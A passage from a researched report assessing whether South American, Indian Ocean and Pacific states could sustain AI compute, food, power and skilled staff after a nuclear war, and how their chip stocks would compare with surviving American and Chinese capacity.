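| Green Capital | Chubut | 300 MW | 3,000 MW | leasing land, looking for investors |
| Bahía Blanca free trade zone | Buenos Aires province | 30 MW | not stated | early construction |

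None of this capacity was running in September, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*. Stargate Argentina shows that an announced project can be far from construction. The government announced the $25 billion project two weeks before the 2025 midterm elections, but OpenAI had not promised any of its own money, according to Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). Seven months later, the project had no site or timetable and nobody had submitted it to the government's investment scheme, according to the same newspaper's *Chau GPT?* (2026). In August, Sur Energy's co-founder was still waiting for OpenAI to sign a contract.

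Investors worry most about politics. The scheme, known as RIGI, promises large projects 30 years of stable tax and currency rules, but some investors are waiting to see who wins the 2027 presidential election before they trust it. Connections are also a problem. "Saying you have power is not enough," a consultant told Miller, because somebody still has to build the power lines and fibre.

If one of these sites were built, it could be among the best places in the world to run AI after a nuclear war. Pampa's site would be next to a power station that burns gas from the surrounding fields, so it would need neither ships nor long transmission lines. But it would need a few years' supply of drilling equipment on hand, as well as the chips.

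Argentina could find it harder to keep its skilled workers than its gas. The University of Buenos Aires and other public universities train good computer scientists, and the country has exported software for two decades. But the government has sharply cut spending on science and universities since late 2023, and many researchers have left for better-paid jobs abroad.

### Chile and Uruguay

Chile led Latam-GPT, the closest thing the region has had to a joint AI project. CENIA, a national AI centre in Santiago, coordinated dozens of institutions across Latin America that collected text in Spanish and Portuguese. The team released a first version in February 2026. They built it by training one of Meta's Llama models on Amazon's cloud, so they relied on a foreign model and foreign-owned machines. A university in Arica, in Chile's far north, planned a cluster of 96 Nvidia H200 chips for later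 work. The cluster would be able to run a dozen copies of Kimi K2, but it would not be quite big enough to retrain all the model's weights.

Microsoft and Google already run data centres around Santiago, and Amazon is building a very large one. But Chile imports almost all its oil and would be short of food in a severe nuclear winter, so it would depend on Argentina for both. The whole region would benefit from Chile's copper mines and its engineers' long experience of restoring power and communications after earthquakes.

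Uruguay is probably the most stable democracy in South America. It could feed itself in every war scenario in the famine study, and Google is building a data centre near Montevideo. Nearly all of its electricity comes from hydropower, wind and plant waste, which would all produce less in the cold and dark. With about 3.5 million people, it has too few engineers to run a large AI programme alone, but it might be a good neutral site for a programme shared by Brazil and Argentina.

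Paraguay owns half of Itaipu, a 14 GW dam on its border with Brazil, and normally sells much of its share to Brazil. In May 2026 it announced plans for a data centre with backing from Taiwan.

### Pooling chips, power and people

If Brazil has half of Latin America's data-centre capacity, the regional total is about 1.4 GW by JLL's measure, and a good part of that is in Mexico. The five countries together therefore have less capacity than Australia. Pooling their resources would add only a little to Brazil's stock of chips, but much more to its supply of food, gas and specialists.

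The electricity links already exist, though they are small. A converter station at Garabi, near the Argentine border, can pass about 2.2 GW between Argentina and Brazil. This is under 3% of Brazil's average electricity use, but more than twice what all its data centres need. The link needs a converter because Brazil's grid runs at 60 cycles a second and its southern neighbours' grids run at 50. The converter relies on large power semiconductors that nobody in the region makes, so it might be one of the first links to fail permanently. Dams on shared rivers, such as Itaipu, would last longer. Some of Itaipu's generators already produce power at 50 cycles and others at 60.

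Submarine cables connect São Paulo state with Uruguay and Argentina, and land cables cross the Andes to Chile. These would let researchers in Buenos Aires use a machine in Brazil, but they are far too slow to join data centres in different countries into one ordinary training system. Some newer training methods need much less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, but the method wastes some computing and the model was a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.

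Moving the chips would be simpler. São Paulo and Buenos Aires are a little over 2,000 kilometres apart by road, and a few dozen trucks could carry several thousand chips with their servers. Australia and New Zealand would need a ship or a plane. Agreeing where to put the chips would be harder, because whichever country hosted them could keep them.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil and Argentina both had secretive nuclear programmes under military rule, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which still sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear sites. A shared AI centre could borrow the idea, with staff from both countries at every site.

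### Whether neighbours would keep trading in a famine

The food figures suggest that Argentina and Brazil could both gain from trade. At the low end of Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues' estimates, Argentina would have enough food left over for about 125 million people, more than the 77 million Brazilians who would have none if farmers kept their animals. At the high end, Argentina could save almost 300 million people from famine, although that number seems to include its own population. Brazil could trade diesel, transformers and motors for the food. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues also expect exports to help Argentina buy the imports that keep its essential infrastructure running.

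The region's record during shortages is less encouraging. When Argentina ran short of gas in 2004, it began cutting exports to Chile despite its contracts, and within a few years it had stopped nearly all of them. Chilean power stations switched to diesel, and Chile built terminals to import gas by sea. Argentine governments have also restricted wheat and beef exports several times to keep prices down at home, even when the country faced no famine.

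Electricity is a better precedent. When drought emptied Brazil's reservoirs in 2021, Argentina and Uruguay sold it power at high prices. They had power to spare, but they might not in a nuclear winter, which would hit every country at once. Even without a war, a drought can hit several neighbours together. The one that began in 2020 was the worst in a century and struck Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, as Otero Justo notes in *A Threat to Global Food Security* (2023).

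Trade would be most likely to last if each side supplied something the other needed every month. If either country stopped its shipments, it would soon lose the other's, which would be grain for Brazil and parts and fuel for Argentina. Long-term promises, such as food now for a share in an AI model next year, would be much easier to break. Brazil might also be tempted to seize what it could not buy, since it has more than four times Argentina's population and a larger army. Nothing in recent history suggests that it would, but no modern Brazilian government has dealt with hunger among 77 million of its citizens.

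### What the Treaty of Tlatelolco covers

All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean belong to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967. They promise not to make, test, acquire or host nuclear weapons. In a separate protocol, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members.

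India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea never made the promise. Some of the five powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, added statements that they might reconsider if a member state took part in an attack with a nuclear power's help. Nobody could enforce the protocol during a nuclear war. It also does not protect against soot, the end of trade, a cyberattack or a conventional missile aimed at a data centre.

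The treaty helps by keeping out foreign nuclear weapons, which would be obvious targets. But the absence of important foreign bases probably protects South America more. Australia, for example, belongs to a similar treaty for the South Pacific, the Treaty of Rarotonga, but still hosts Pine Gap.

The closest South American parallel to Pine Gap is a Chinese ground station in Neuquén, which has a large antenna for communicating with spacecraft far from Earth. American officials suspect that the Chinese military could also use it to track satellites. It matters much less to a nuclear war than Pine Gap does, so a nuclear strike on it seems unlikely. But it is in the same province as several of the proposed data centres, and an American-owned AI site nearby would give enemies of the United States a reason to consider attacking the area too.

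### Compared with Australia

| | The five South American countries | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 290 million | about 28 million |
| Working data centres | under 1.4 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Electricity left in a severe nuclear winter | just under 60% in Brazil, just over 80% in Argentina | 81% |
| Diesel | mostly from local crude and refineries in Brazil and Argentina | about a fifth refined at home, mainly from imported crude |
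| Large transformers | made in Brazil with local steel | made in Melbourne with imported steel |
| Food in a severe nuclear winter | surplus in Argentina if it adapts, severe shortage possible in Brazil | large surplus |
| Likely nuclear targets | none obvious | Pine Gap, North West Cape and HMAS Stirling |

Over the first five years Australia looks stronger, because it has more chips on order, more food per person and a government that people mostly trust. Over twenty years the comparison is closer, because Brazil could keep more of its heavy industry going and has far more people to train, and neither Brazil nor Argentina is likely to lose a city to a nuclear strike.

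Political instability is the main reason to doubt this. Argentina had five presidents in two weeks during the 2001 crisis, when banks froze people's savings and the country defaulted on its debt. In January 2023 rioters stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. Criminal gangs control parts of Brazil's big cities and would try to control food and fuel during a famine.

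Brazil and Argentina do have recent experience of coping with crises. Brazil's courts and elections survived the coup plot. During Argentina's 2001 crisis, millions of people joined barter clubs and provinces printed their own money. Australians have not recently lived through the failure of their banks or currency. Experience of such crises would help people get by, but it is less clear that it would help anyone run a large technical project for ten years.

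Brazil alone has enough chips to run existing models, the first of the four levels. On the estimates above, Harpia and Santos Dumont have roughly 1,500 chips between them. If 9% failed each year, about 365 would still work after fifteen years. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, that would be enough for nearly 30 copies of Kimi K2. Brazil also has a good chance of keeping the chips powered, because it can repair the grid.

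Maritaca and the Latam-GPT team have already reached the second level, which is adapting models. Brazil could continue this work with saved open-weight models if it could persuade its engineers to stay in data centres while their families were short of food.

At the third level, Brazil could train a model like Kimi K2 from scratch, but not one on the 2026 frontier. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take Harpia about 66 years. It would take under two years on 47,000 AI chips, but that is a generous estimate of how many Brazil has, and gathering them all in one place would be very difficult. One large new data centre could shorten the run considerably. TikTok has promised more than R$200 billion for one at Pecém, on the north-eastern coast, with a first stage due in 2027. A 200 MW site could hold about 130,000 AI chips, though TikTok may fill much of it with ordinary servers for video.

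The region could not reach the fourth level, making AI chips, soon enough to be useful. Zilia's packaging plant would run out of imported wafers within weeks or months. After that, its technicians might be most useful for moving working memory chips from broken circuit boards to new ones.

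## Iceland, Indonesia, Singapore and South Africa

Outside Australasia and South America, four countries each have something that an AI programme would badly need after a nuclear war. Iceland has electricity that needs no fuel, Indonesia has 285 million people and a great deal of coal, Singapore has chips and chip engineers, and South Africa can turn coal into diesel. Each also has a weakness that could cancel its advantage.

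The table adds two small Pacific states that do well on food. The food figures come from Xia and colleagues, who left out Singapore. The number of people without food is for the case where there is no trade and people eat half of the feed grain.

| Country | Population now (millions) | Output of crops and fish at 27 Tg | Output at 150 Tg | Without food at 150 Tg (millions, of the 2010 population) | Main source of electricity |
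|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.4 | −29.1% | −64.5% | 0 of 0.3 | rivers and geothermal steam |
| Indonesia | 285 | −13.9% | −64.5% | 122.7 of 240.7 | coal |
| Singapore | 6.1 | not modelled | not modelled | not modelled | imported gas |
| South Africa | 63 | −31.2% | −86.2% | 41.4 of 51.5 | coal |
| Solomon Islands | 0.8 | −8.9% | −14.4% | 0 of 0.5 | diesel |
| Vanuatu | 0.3 | −2.9% | −13.6% | not given | diesel |

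### Iceland

Blöchliger's *Powering the electricity sector in the face of climate change* puts Iceland's electricity use at about 20 terawatt-hours a year, virtually all of it from rivers and geothermal steam. The system already runs at full capacity, but three aluminium smelters use roughly 60% of the power. They would close once ships stopped bringing alumina, which would free about 1.4 GW.

Many of the rivers carry meltwater from glaciers, so colder summers would reduce their flow. Even if hydropower fell by half, Iceland would still have over 60% of its normal electricity, and everyone except the smelters uses only about 40%. Distributing the power would be harder, because parts of the grid still use wooden pylons from the 1970s and 1980s, and a bottleneck keeps some eastern hydropower from reaching the populous south-west.

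Iceland's power companies did not renew their contracts with cryptocurrency miners in 2024 and turned to AI customers instead. The data-centre company Verne agreed to host about 4,600 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips for the cloud firm Nscale, using 15 megawatts (Verne, 2025). BeBeez's *Verne and Nscale complete first phase of AI deployment in Iceland* (2026) reported that the first phase was complete by April. Another AI cloud firm, Nebius, took 10 megawatts from Verne (Digitalisation World, *Verne strikes 10MW deal with Nebius to further expand Europe’s AI capacity*).

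Nscale's chips would equal about 11,500 H100s, at 2.5 H100 equivalents each. Nebius would add about 6,700 if it runs older chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. The total would be about 18,000, or 46 per thousand residents, about the same ratio as in the United States. Together, the chips could train a model like Kimi K2 in about five days. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take five and a half years if 9% of the chips failed each year.

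A shortage of people would limit Iceland long before a shortage of power did. The country had 396,500 inhabitants at the end of June, according to Statistics Iceland (2026), so a team as large as the one behind Llama 3 would take one in every 800 Icelanders. Iceland has some experience of adapting models, as Miðeind, a small company in Reykjavik, worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic.

In the models, nobody in Iceland goes without food in any of the six wars, and Boyd and Wilson calculate that 3,486 kilocalories per person per day would remain after the worst one. But Iceland grows almost none of the four crops that Xia and colleagues simulated, so its 64.5% loss is mostly a forecast about fish. The October catch was 106,000 tonnes, according to Statistics Iceland's *News archive*, or about 270 kilograms per inhabitant, though much of it normally becomes fishmeal and oil. The boats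 run on imported fuel, so Iceland could have a famine if its government failed to save diesel for them.

Iceland's experience after the 1815 eruption of Tambora, the biggest in recorded history, is another reason for doubt. Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, looked for records of what happened on 31 large islands after the eruption and found that Iceland had poor harvests and food shortages. The eruption cooled the world's land by about 1.9°C in 1816. A severe nuclear winter would cool it much more, but Iceland now has trawlers and heated greenhouses, which it lacked then.

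Iceland has no army, but it belongs to NATO, and American submarine-hunting aircraft use the airfield at Keflavik. Verne's campus is on a former NATO base beside that airfield, so one warhead aimed at the runway would probably also destroy most of the country's AI chips. The same peninsula has active volcanoes, and an eruption in 2023 cut a power line there. The review *No Place to Hide?* calls Iceland's results "very conflicting", which seems fair. In a war that did not involve NATO, Iceland would be one of the best places in the world to keep a few thousand chips running.

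### Indonesia

Indonesia easily passes Boyd and Wilson's food test at 27 Tg, with 4,227 kilocalories per person per day, and narrowly fails it at 150 Tg, with 1,854. The published crop results lower the second figure to about 1,660. No study covers the range between 47 and 150 Tg. If the food supply fell in a straight line between those two levels, Indonesia would begin to fail the test at about 118 Tg, well above the 68 Tg that a scaled-down version of the worst war might produce.

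Xia and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the worst case in their famine study. Under the study's rationing rule, 1,660 kilocalories per person would feed 87% of Indonesians, but the study's estimate is enough food for only about half. Palm oil may explain most of the difference. It made up more than half of the food energy Indonesia produced in 2013, Boyd and Wilson's baseline year, and nobody can live on it alone. Xia and colleagues also didn't simulate oil palms, which are tropical trees and might do worse in the cold than rice.

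The Tambora eruption took place in Indonesia, so its effects on food there should be relevant. Wilson and colleagues judge that food production on Java, the most populous island, did not suffer. They reason mainly that farm exports stayed steady and would have fallen in a serious shortage. This is weak evidence, because a colonial government can keep exporting while its subjects go hungry. Rice consumption per person did decline on Java between 1815 and 1830, though the researchers attribute this to longer-term trends. On Sumbawa, where the volcano stands, and on neighbouring Lombok, tens of thousands of people starved.

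Indonesia is already the second-largest producer of farmed seaweed. Jehn and colleagues report that seaweed could supply a significant share of the world's calories after a loss of sunlight, especially in Southeast Asia.

Energy is one of Indonesia's strengths. The country mines around 800 million tonnes of coal a year and exports well over half of it, so its power stations could burn coal for decades. But most of the mines are on Borneo and Sumatra, while more than half of the people live on Java, so the coal has to cross the sea by barge. In January 2022 the government banned coal exports for several weeks because domestic power stations were running short, although Indonesia was the world's largest exporter of thermal coal.

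The barges need diesel, and Indonesia imports much of its oil. Since 2025 it has required diesel to contain 40% palm-oil biodiesel. In a severe nuclear winter, palm oil would be a large part of the food supply and the easiest replacement for imported fuel, so the government would have to divide it between the two uses.

Indonesia's school completion rate is low, but about 65 million of its adults have finished upper secondary school, more than twice Australia's population. Indonesia could train more replacement engineers than any other island state.

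Indonesia has much less experience of AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run cloud regions around Jakarta, but nobody publishes a reliable count of the AI chips in them. The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo built and released Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and regional languages, by further training foreign open-weight models. Indonesian engineers have therefore reached the second level of AI capacity. A single large data centre with its own coal supply could keep them at that level for years.

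It is harder to judge whether Indonesia would hold together. Boyd and Wilson warn of social or political instability, which the country also went through in 1998. A financial crisis shrank the economy by 13% that year, food prices soared, riots killed more than 1,000 people and President Suharto resigned after three decades in power. Indonesia then became a democracy and, apart from East Timor, stayed together, though many observers had doubted it would. But in 1998 it could buy food abroad with help from foreign lenders, which it might not be able to do after a nuclear war.

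### Singapore

Singapore had more than 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity across more than 70 sites in 2024, according to its government. That is more than Brazil has and nearly as much as Australia, on an island smaller than New York City. As elsewhere, most of this capacity serves ordinary cloud customers. Nvidia's sales figures overstate the number of AI chips in Singapore. The company billed customers there for 18% of its revenue in its 2025 financial year but sent less than 2% of its shipments there, because foreign companies place orders through their Singapore offices.

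No southern state has as many people who understand both chips and models as Singapore. About 35,000 people work in its semiconductor industry, and its fabs make flash memory and older kinds of processor. AI Singapore, a national programme, has trained the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, some from scratch.

None of this would work for long without ships. Singapore imports more than 90% of its food and generates about 95% of its electricity from gas, all of it imported by pipeline or tanker. Rice importers must keep roughly two months' supply in government warehouses. The fabs would stop within weeks or months without a constant flow of silicon, chemicals and spare parts.

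The chips would be easy to move, but the fabs would have to stay. An Nvidia server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips in their servers weigh a little over 160 tonnes. Two large cargo planes could carry them, and a third could take the switches and cables. Singapore has the planes and, in normal times, one of the largest stores of fuel in Asia. The newest racks weigh about 1.4 tonnes each and could go only to a site with liquid cooling.

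The nearest destination is Johor, in Malaysia, which is across a causeway from Singapore and already has many large data centres. Singaporean staff could keep their families together and might even commute. Malaysia could feed itself after any war that produced up to 47 Tg of soot, but at 150 Tg about 10 million of its 28 million people would have no food. It has also put its own people first in much milder conditions. In June 2022 it banned chicken exports to control prices at home, cutting off about a third of Singapore's chicken supply.

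Australia would be a better partner in a severe winter. Perth is nearly 4,000 kilometres from Singapore, about five hours by air. Singapore's armed forces already train pilots near Perth and soldiers in Queensland, so the two governments would have working contacts and aircrews who know the route. Australia has the food and power that Singapore lacks, and would gain chip engineers it could not find at home.

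Singapore's people could instead stay and import food. Feeding 6.1 million people 2,200 kilocalories a day takes about 1.4 million tonnes of wheat a year, or some 25 shiploads. Australia usually exports more than ten times that much. Singapore could trade refined fuel for the wheat. Its tanks often hold around 10 million barrels of diesel and jet fuel, or about 1.6 billion litres, while New Zealand burns 11 million litres of diesel a day. But the fuel would not be replaced, and Singapore would also need gas delivered by tanker to generate electricity.

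Singapore would have to bargain quickly and carefully. Once the chips had left, it would have little to trade for the next year's wheat, so its leaders might refuse to release the chips without a promise to feed or admit the whole population. American and other foreign companies also own many of the machines. The most likely result might be that a few thousand engineers would leave on their own in the first weeks, while aircraft were still flying, and most of the hardware would stay behind in buildings without power.

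### South Africa

South Africa's food supply would be poor for a southern country. With 27 Tg of soot, its food output falls by 31%, and 4.6 million people have no food even if people eat half of the feed grain. With 150 Tg, four-fifths of the population has no food. Resuming trade would barely reduce that share, because other countries would have so little to sell.

Maize is probably the reason. A normal South African harvest of around 15 million tonnes holds about 2,300 kilocalories per person per day, if none of it goes to animals. An 86% fall would leave about 320. Much of the maize grows on a high plateau that already has frosty winters, and the crop model leaves out killing frosts, so the real harvest could be even smaller.

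*No Place to Hide?* nevertheless lists Southern Africa among the regions that might be more resilient to nuclear winter, citing an earlier study. The country tables are hard to reconcile with that. Mozambique does better than South Africa, but it loses about half its output, and 9.4 million of its 24 million people have no food. In Zimbabwe, 9.4 million of 13.1 million people have no food. South Africa would have no neighbour with grain to spare, and hungry people would cross its borders.

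South Africa is otherwise well placed to cope with a loss of trade. Under apartheid it faced an oil embargo, and the state company Sasol built a complex at Secunda that turns coal into petrol and diesel. The complex still makes perhaps a quarter of the country's liquid fuel, using coal from local mines rather than imported oil. No other candidate has anything like it. The apartheid government also enriched its own uranium and built six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled around 1990. Many of the engineers have since retired, but their work shows what South African industry could do when foreigners would not sell to it.

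Coal supplies just over 80% of South Africa's electricity, so the loss of sunlight would hardly affect the grid. But in 2023 the state power company, Eskom, cut off customers in rotation on more than 300 days, mainly because its old coal stations kept failing. The cuts have been far rarer since early 2024. Without imported parts, frequent cuts would surely return, although less industry would be competing for the power. The Koeberg nuclear station near Cape Town provides about 5% of the supply, but it needs imported fuel roughly every 18 months.

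A small AI site would need very little of this power. Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, planned to install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa in 2025. If the chips had enough memory, they could run about 375 copies of Kimi K2, or train a similar model in a month. They would draw about 4.5 megawatts, and operators could put them beside a coal power station and give them priority for its electricity. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have cloud regions in the country.

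South Africa has good universities in Cape Town, Johannesburg, Stellenbosch and Pretoria. The Deep Learning Indaba, Africa's best-known gathering of AI researchers, began in Johannesburg in 2017. Lelapa AI, a local company, has built a small model for five African languages. The country's researchers could adapt existing models, and might train modest ones if they had food and safety.

Inequality makes both less likely. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it), Iceland scores 23.6 and South Africa about 63, the highest of any country with reliable figures. The surveys measure slightly different things, but the gap is very large. In July 2021, when South Africa had plenty of food, the jailing of former president Jacob Zuma set off a week of riots and looting in which more than 350 people died. Crowds emptied shops and warehouses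 and blocked the main road to the port of Durban.

South Africa's prospects therefore depend on the amount of soot more than those of almost any other candidate. It could feed everyone after a war that produced 5 Tg of soot, and would have coal, fuel and a reasonable number of chips, but after a 150 Tg war it would be trying to protect data centres and power stations during a famine.

### The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu

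*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, the published version of Boyd and Wilson's study, lists the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the five most resilient island nations. In the preprint's scenario with 150 Tg of soot, the two countries would still have 2,939 and 3,146 kilocalories of food per person per day, respectively, enough to feed another 363,000 people in total.

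Those figures are uncertain because islanders mostly eat sweet potatoes, taro, yams and other crops that Xia and colleagues did not simulate. The small losses in the tables probably reflect fish more than farming, but Boyd and Wilson applied them to all food. Still, many families grow what they eat without fertiliser or machinery, so the end of trade would harm them much less than people in Auckland or Jakarta. Jehn and colleagues think both countries could maintain traditional ways of life.

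The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have almost no computing capacity. Neither country has a large data centre or a pool of engineers to run one. Peak electricity demand in Honiara, the capital of the Solomon Islands, is less than 20 megawatts, supplied mostly by imported diesel, while the Colossus supercomputer draws 300 megawatts. In December 2024, an earthquake led to a fire at the station where Vanuatu's only international cable comes ashore, and the country lost most of its internet access for days.

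They could run a model on a single server, and Vanuatu's power company has run some of its generators on coconut oil. If somebody had left a server and open-weight models in Port Vila before the war, doctors and mechanics there could use them until a part failed that nobody could replace.

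## Whether a southern state would be ahead of the surviving powers

Australia could probably run AI for fifteen years after a nuclear war and still never lead the field. Its position would also depend on what remained of the United States and China, which would depend mostly on which countries fought each other.

### A war between India and Pakistan

A war between India and Pakistan would leave every American and Chinese data centre standing, along with the factories in Taiwan that make their chips. Such a war would use less than 3% of the world's nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Famine* (2022), a report by IPPNW, an international association of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons.

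The harm to American and Chinese AI would come through food and trade. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that food, energy, trade and finance are now so closely linked that even a limited nuclear war could cause failures far from any explosion. Both countries could feed themselves after the smallest of the India-Pakistan wars in the famine study. But after the largest, most Americans would have no food if trade stopped, and an AI industry could lose its staff even if no bomb had damaged it.

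Trade might not stop completely. A country with most of the world's AI chips would have a lot to offer Australia in exchange for wheat. Australia might end up with more chips than before the war, but it would still be far behind that country.

### A war between NATO and Russia that spares China

Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, thinks the main danger of a nuclear war is who would hold power afterwards. He doubts that current arsenals could kill everyone, but a war with Russia could largely destroy the NATO economies and their chip supply chains. China would then dominate the world system and the development of powerful AI, and Shulman fears that one dictator's values could become permanent. His argument doesn't depend on an extreme nuclear winter, because the bombs alone would remove China's rivals.

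A nuclear winter could weaken the argument. At 27 Tg of soot, close to the estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, more than half of China's people would have no food, and the government might not survive. But about 600 million people, more than 20 times Australia's population, would still have food.

China could also make chips, which no southern state could. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, but that is still a lot by southern standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year, with Nvidia's chips providing over 60%. If Nvidia supplies 60% of a year's growth, 4% of its output is about 900,000 H100 equivalents, three times the middle estimate of Australia's whole stock.

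Huawei needs foreign memory to keep this up. If the war spared South Korea and Taiwan, their chipmakers would have lost most of their other customers and might have to sell to China.

The writer Shulman was answering objected that the United States might attack China during the war to keep its position. He also pointed out that hardly anyone has studied how likely a permanent dictatorship would be, or how much it would matter which country built powerful AI first. The first point matters more for the Southern Hemisphere. If American leaders thought as Shulman does, they would have a reason to make sure China did not escape the war.

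### A war that ruins all the leading powers

Only a war that wrecked both the United States and China would give a southern state a real chance to lead. In 1982, Preddey and colleagues tried to picture the world ten years after a northern nuclear war, and listed Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, New Zealand and Indonesia among the economies that would still work. They assumed that Australia would be attacked, but thought it might be among the first attacked countries to recover.

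India would also be a rival to a southern state if it stayed out of the war. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts announced data centres of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but only smaller ones in Australia. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of AI computing by the end of the decade. The Gulf states would have plenty of oil and gas to run their data centres, but they import most of their food and host American bases. India's harvests depend on a monsoon that soot would weaken.

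### How much northern computing would have to survive

A simple formula shows how badly a northern power would have to be damaged to lose its lead. Suppose it has a share N of the world's AI computing before the war, and a group of southern states has a share S. If the southern group can use all its chips, the northern power stays ahead as long as

usable fraction of northern chips > S ÷ N

If the southern group starts with 2% of the world's chips and the northern power with 70%, the northern power needs to keep only about 3% of its chips working to stay ahead. If the southern group can use only half of its own chips, the northern power needs only about 1.5%.

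In May 2026 the United States had about 72% of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, or 14.4 million, and China had about 10%, or 2 million. The table uses three estimates of the southern stock. The first is the low estimate for Australia alone. The second adds a generous estimate of 47,000 for Brazil and a few thousand chips elsewhere. The third makes the same additions to the middle estimate for Australia, 300,000, which assumes that all the chips Firmus and Sharon AI have announced were already in the country.

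| Southern stock (H100 equivalents) | Share of the world total | United States stays ahead if it can use more than | China stays ahead if it can use more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.25% | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 350,000 | 1.75% | 2.4% | 17.5% |

The illustrative 2% is therefore slightly higher than even the generous estimate for the whole south. The percentages in the table are probably also too high, because the world's stock has grown since May.

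China's share is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Using that share would double the Chinese thresholds, to between 5% and 35%. China is therefore much easier to overtake than the United States, and a war that hit the two equally hard would probably leave the United States ahead.

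New data centres could make a southern state such as Australia far more capable in absolute terms without helping it gain on the United States. A finished Western Downs campus would hold about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach about 135 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, and the campus would be less than 1% of it.

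The survival of one large American site could be enough to keep a southern state from being ahead. The chips that Oracle delivered to Stargate Abilene in Texas in the summer of 2026 are probably equivalent to about 330,000 H100s, nearly as many as the largest southern stock in the table. That site may be unlikely to survive, because Dyess Air Force Base, which has long-range bombers, is on the edge of the city. But the United States has 5,427 data centres, according to Stanford HAI, and although most hold few AI chips, an enemy would find it hard to destroy every one that holds many.

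### Power and staff during a famine

A chip that survives the bombs is useful only with electricity and people to run it. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, cite an estimate that about 600 warheads could destroy up to 60% of American industry and kill up to 40% of the population. If 60% of AI chips were also destroyed, the remaining 40% would be about 5.8 million H100 equivalents.

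| Surviving American chips with power and staff | Share of the pre-war stock | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 576,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.8% | 115,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.2% | 29,000 |

In the first case, the United States would have a larger stock of chips than any southern state. In the second, its stock would be the largest only if few of Australia's announced chips had arrived. In the third, its stock would be smaller than every southern state's.

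Reaching these levels would take little power. At the power Colossus uses per chip, 115,000 chips would draw about 170 megawatts, which one gas power station could supply. A few hundred people could probably run the sites.

Even the worst famine would leave the United States with enough people, since the 6 million or so who still had food would outnumber the whole population of New Zealand. It is unclear whether they could run anything, because the calculation doesn't cover how they would keep control of the food while the rest starved. A military unit could in principle guard a data centre, a gas field and a grain store, but its commander would have to think the data centre was worth the effort.

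Conditions could also get worse after the first year. In its 1979 study *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected the economy to keep shrinking for some years as people used up stockpiles and machines wore out faster than factories could replace them. OTA thought some Soviet factory workers might have to work in the fields because tractors had no fuel. It acknowledged that these estimates assume the war would end promptly. If fighting continued, whatever the survivors produced might go to the army.

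Nobody has properly estimated the usable fraction. According to an American government survey of Cold War damage studies, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, analysts had not even properly formulated the question of how the two sides would recover. The lead in AI could therefore depend on whether the fraction is 0.2% or 4%, and there is little evidence to choose between them.

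A southern lead might also be short. If chips in both hemispheres failed at the same rate, American engineers would need to reconnect only about one in twenty of their surviving chips to match the middle estimate for Australia, whether they did it in the second year or the tenth. Idle chips in dry buildings would probably last longer than Australia's, which would be in use.

Southern states could try to collect some of those chips first. Preddey and colleagues suggested in 1982 that New Zealand might need to send expeditions for scarce goods, and gave silicon chips as an example. Servers with 100,000 H100s would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, a small load for a cargo ship. Fallout would be a smaller obstacle than many people expect, because radiation falls to about a thousandth of its first-hour level within two weeks (Martin 1982, *The global health effects of nuclear war*) and keeps falling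 after that. But survivors might see the expedition as looting and shoot at it, so a crew would probably do better if it brought wheat to trade.

### Submarines, armies and seized data centres

No southern state has nuclear weapons, so a southern state that led in AI would have trouble protecting its lead from anyone who still had them. Some northern submarines would almost certainly survive. Their reactors can run for years without refueling, but they carry only about three months of food, so the crews would soon need a friendly port.

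Preddey and colleagues calculated that if a tenth of the American submarine fleet of the time came to New Zealand, 11 boats would arrive with about 1,300 crew and several hundred nuclear weapons. They thought many sailors might prefer to go home and look for their families. New Zealand could keep the weapons and become a nuclear power, or dismantle them to avoid becoming a target. The crews could also be useful, because they would include reactor operators and electricians used to repairing equipment far from any supplier.

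A captain could also threaten his hosts, and a surviving government could do so on a larger scale. In 1974 President Nixon directed planners in NSDM-242 to keep some nuclear forces in reserve for protection and coercion during and after a major war. The directive did not mention neutral southern states, but a government with such a reserve could use it to demand food, ports or computing from them.

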